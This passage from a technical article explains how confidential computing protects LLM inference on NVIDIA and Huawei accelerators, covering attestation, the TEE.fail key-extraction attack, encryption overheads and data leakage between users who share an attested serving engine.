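6. **Encrypted transfer.** The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory. The driver therefore places encrypted data in a shared "bounce buffer", from which the GPU copies them into its own protected memory and decrypts them. A counter makes the GPU reject a replayed message.
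7. **Computation.** The GPU works on plaintext, with the same KV cache and block table as an ordinary GPU. The answer returns in encrypted form.

Not every confidential service protects the user's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping the weights secret and keeping user data secret as separate goals. A service that pursues only the first decrypts Ana's letter before passing it into the protected area. NVIDIA's documentation includes an arrangement for AI companies that rent dedicated machines. It excludes the machine's owner, but the AI company's own host software and administrators remain trusted.

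### Accelerators with and without a protected CPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator into the protected area. In the first, the accelerator itself can decrypt and isolate data and attest to its own state. If users encrypt their data directly for the accelerator, the host only forwards ciphertext and needs no protection. Otherwise, a protected CPU prepares the data, as with the H100.

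The second design attaches an ordinary accelerator to a protected CPU. Either the hardware lets only the protected area use the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine counts as protected. Data crosses the link between the two chips unencrypted, so according to the paper, this design isn't completely secure.

In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues built a system in which the host has access only to ciphertext. They changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU), so that users have to trust only the NPU. The NPU removes the host's access to the memory involved before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before restoring access. The host still supplies the list of tasks to run and could add one that copies plaintext out, so the NPU verifies the list first.

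GUARDAIN slowed one pass with a 2,000-token input by 0.91 percent on a 125-million-parameter model and by 0.028 percent on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It supports only one tenant per NPU, and its threat model excludes side channels. Dhar and colleagues argue that large models nearly fill a chip's memory, leaving little to divide between tenants. That is a good argument against partitioning the chip but not against batching, where users share one copy of the weights.

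### Which parts are encrypted

The H100 does not encrypt its main memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues note that code and data have to be in plaintext there while the GPU works on them. Firewalls in the chip keep the host and other GPUs out of the protected region and hide most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers read all 4.2 million register addresses from the host, 7.94 percent returned a value in normal mode and 0.02 percent in confidential mode. They ask NVIDIA to explain what the 1,042 registers still readable in confidential mode do.

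In the newer Blackwell generation, memory protection depends on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips outside the GPU's package, and NVIDIA's release notes state that traffic to them is encrypted. The B200 has its memory inside the package. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that data in this memory are also encrypted, but its list of encrypted boundaries includes only the links and the command channel. Without clearer documentation, it is safer to assume that the B200 relies on access control to protect data in memory, as the H100 does.

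A plausible reason for the difference is that an attacker can attach a probe to the wires between a GPU and external memory chips, but reaching memory inside the GPU package means opening it, which would probably destroy the chip.

| | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind firewalls | Probably the same; sources unclear | Encrypted traffic to external memory |
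| PCIe link to the CPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Not applicable; one GPU per virtual machine |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted for speed. When a large model is split across the GPUs, intermediate results computed from Ana's letter cross these connections, and someone who tapped them could record the results.

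### What the host can still see

Gu, Valdez and colleagues also examined six data paths between the protected virtual machine and an H100. They found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of most messages but leaves some of the surrounding information readable or changeable.

| Path | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Which commands are pending; changed queue positions could skip, repeat or reorder them |
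| The driver's memory transfers | Their approximate size, from timing |
| Reports of memory faults | That a fault occurred |
| Shared CPU-GPU address space | Queue positions and completion signals during setup |
| Erasure of freed memory | When it happens; the host can alter the completion signal |
| CUDA, which carries prompts and results | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these findings exposes the text of a prompt. But the last path matters most to Ana, and the researchers could only infer how it should work. A false completion signal might also make the driver reuse memory before the GPU has erased it, though they don't demonstrate such an attack. All the tests used a single H100, so they provide little evidence about Blackwell or servers with several GPUs.

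### Forged attestation

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that undermines attestation itself. They placed a device between a server's memory modules and its motherboard to record the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000.

The attack works because the CPU encrypts memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers compared ciphertexts while the CPU performed cryptographic operations and recovered secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation documents. An operator with such a key can sign a document that describes a protected machine while running the service on an unprotected one. Ana's device would accept the document and send the letter.

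The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection through the CPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out that the virtual machine fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. GUARDAIN avoids this attack because it doesn't rely on a protected CPU, but its users depend entirely on the NPU.

AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also called them out of scope, and NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk. These replies make sense if the attacker is a hacker or a dishonest administrator working remotely. They are less reassuring if Ana is worried about the company that owns the building, because it can open the server.

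Services can limit the damage. Ana's device can include a new random number in its request and require the signed document to repeat it, which prevents anyone from reusing an old document. Trail of Bits found that Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp lacked this check, so an attacker who extracted a machine's connection key once could have kept impersonating that machine. Meta has since fixed the flaw. The check doesn't help against TEE.fail, because someone with the signing key can sign a new document. As another safeguard, Apple's service prevents an attacker who controls one machine from steering a chosen user's requests to it.

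### What the user has to trust

Even without a physical attack, Ana has to trust the makers of the CPU and GPU, their firmware, and the secrecy of their signing keys. She also relies on the operating system, GPU driver and serving engine inside the virtual machine, and on the app that checks the attestation for her.

Attestation gives the user's app only a hash of the software, so someone has to read the source code to learn what the software does and confirm that it produces a program with that hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Without one, whoever builds the program could add a function that copies out prompts unnoticed. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds in Meta's service as a high-severity problem.

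An old version of a protected program can be as dangerous as a manipulated one. If the old version has a known flaw and the key service still accepts its hash, an attacker can start it, exploit the flaw and obtain the keys. When operators install a new version, they therefore also have to make the key service reject the old version's hash.

Several large companies run services of this kind. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for its devices. In 2025, Meta introduced Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs on TPUs. OpenAI said the same year that its long-term roadmap included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design but doesn't claim that Claude runs on it.

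Other companies can buy the hardware. NVIDIA has made Protected PCIe generally available for eight-GPU Hopper servers. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected area of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### The cost of encryption

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports throughput losses of 4 to 8 percent on H100s, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. In the paper's tests of Llama 2 on protected Intel CPUs without a GPU, throughput fell by less than 10 percent on one processor, but by 12 to 24 percent on two with TDX.

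For the B200, Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with and without confidential computing on the same server.

| GPUs | Model and SGLang version | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard release | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched | 1 to 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
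| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 3.6% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | About 14% |

SGLang normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy, which caused the large loss in the first row. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue.

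Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs reduces the link's bandwidth by about 10 to 18 percent. This slows prefill the most, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data during that stage, so the average delay per token is smaller for long answers.

Each command that starts work on the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid estimate the delay per decode step by multiplying this figure by the number of commands. For a test program with 181 commands per step, this gives about 2.2 milliseconds, but they measured 3.7, so their advice to treat 12 microseconds as a minimum is sound. Combining the commands into one prepared sequence, called a CUDA graph, reduced the delay to 0.09 milliseconds.

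Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not audit security. NVIDIA also reports "minimal performance overheads" for Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell. Both conclusions apply to tuned software, and an operator who installs a standard release may see much larger slowdowns.

### Two users inside one attested machine

Suppose the assistant runs on an attested machine with a vLLM version older than 0.27.0, and its model is wide enough and its batches large enough to trigger CVE-2026-73558, the addressing error that can give one user another user's result.

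Ana's and Ben's devices both check the attestation, find it valid and send encrypted prompts. The engine decrypts the prompts and puts them in the same batch. A kernel then calculates the wrong address for one of Ben's rows and reads one of Ana's instead. The engine encrypts the resulting answer with Ben's key and sends it to him.

The operator saw only ciphertext throughout, so the confidential computing worked as designed, but Ben still received an answer computed partly from Ana's letter. The encryption may make this error harder to find, because the operator can't inspect the answers.

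Encryption couldn't have prevented this, because its keys separate the protected area from the outside but don't separate Ana's data from Ben's. The virtual machine has one memory key for everyone in it. The GPU's 44 keys are assigned by the type and direction of traffic, not by user. By the time the kernel runs, both users' data are in plaintext in the same memory.

The same applies to a wrong entry in the block table and to timing attacks on a shared prefix cache.

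Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in the protected program, including its libraries, as a risk. Their threat model includes the model's owner, the service provider and a data owner, but they don't analyze the case where two data owners who distrust each other share an engine.

### What attestation of the serving code adds

Attestation can still help protect Ana from Ben if it covers the serving engine. Her app could refuse to send anything to vLLM versions before 0.27.0. If the source is public, reviewers could also check that the engine uses a separate cache salt for each user and clears KV blocks before reuse. Without attestation, Ana would have to trust the provider's claim that it runs the reviewed code. GIFT-CC's separate ownership monitor has an advantage here because a smaller program is easier to review.

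But a hash doesn't show that the code is correct. Users could have verified vLLM's hash for months without noticing the addressing error. The hash is also taken at startup, so it doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the running engine, as Shi and colleagues did when they replaced its block-table function.

Files that the engine loads afterwards are another gap. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program is a general loader that works with many models, and it receives the model's architecture later, along with the weights. Loading a model altered to copy data between users, like the ones Küchler and colleagues built, would not change the loader's hash. The loader would have to verify the model too, for example by accepting only models with approved hashes or running the Batch Isolation Checker. Users also need to verify settings such as cache salts and the token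 budget.

### A boundary for each user

A provider could give Ana and Ben separate attested machines. Ben's engine would then have no access to Ana's plaintext, even if it had the same bug. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| What could go wrong | Shared engine, attested machine | Separate engines and GPUs, no confidential computing | Separate attested machines |
|---|---|---|---|
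| The operator copies the memory | Ciphertext, or blocked access | Plaintext | Ciphertext, or blocked access |
| A kernel reads the wrong row | Can mix Ana's and Ben's data | Stays within one user's data | Stays within one user's data |
| Ben times a guess about Ana's prompt | Possible if they share a prefix cache | No shared cache to test | No shared cache to test |

Giving each user a separate machine is expensive because the provider can't batch requests from different users. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, eight B200s in confidential mode generated 177 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 5,717 for 128 simultaneous requests. At the higher load, encryption reduced throughput by 5.4 percent. If 128 users each had their own eight-GPU machine and sent one request at a time, each machine would generate about 97 percent fewer tokens per second than the shared one. Each user would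 get an answer about four times as fast, but the provider would need 128 machines instead of one.

One machine could also serve users in turn and restart between them. Each restart would require reloading the model over the encrypted link, which carries about 10 GB per second to each GPU. Loading the 80-layer model's 140 GB of weights would take 14 seconds on one link, or 7 if two GPUs each load half. Keeping the weights in memory would avoid the delay, but Ana would then depend on the software inside the machine to erase her KV cache before Ben's request arrives.
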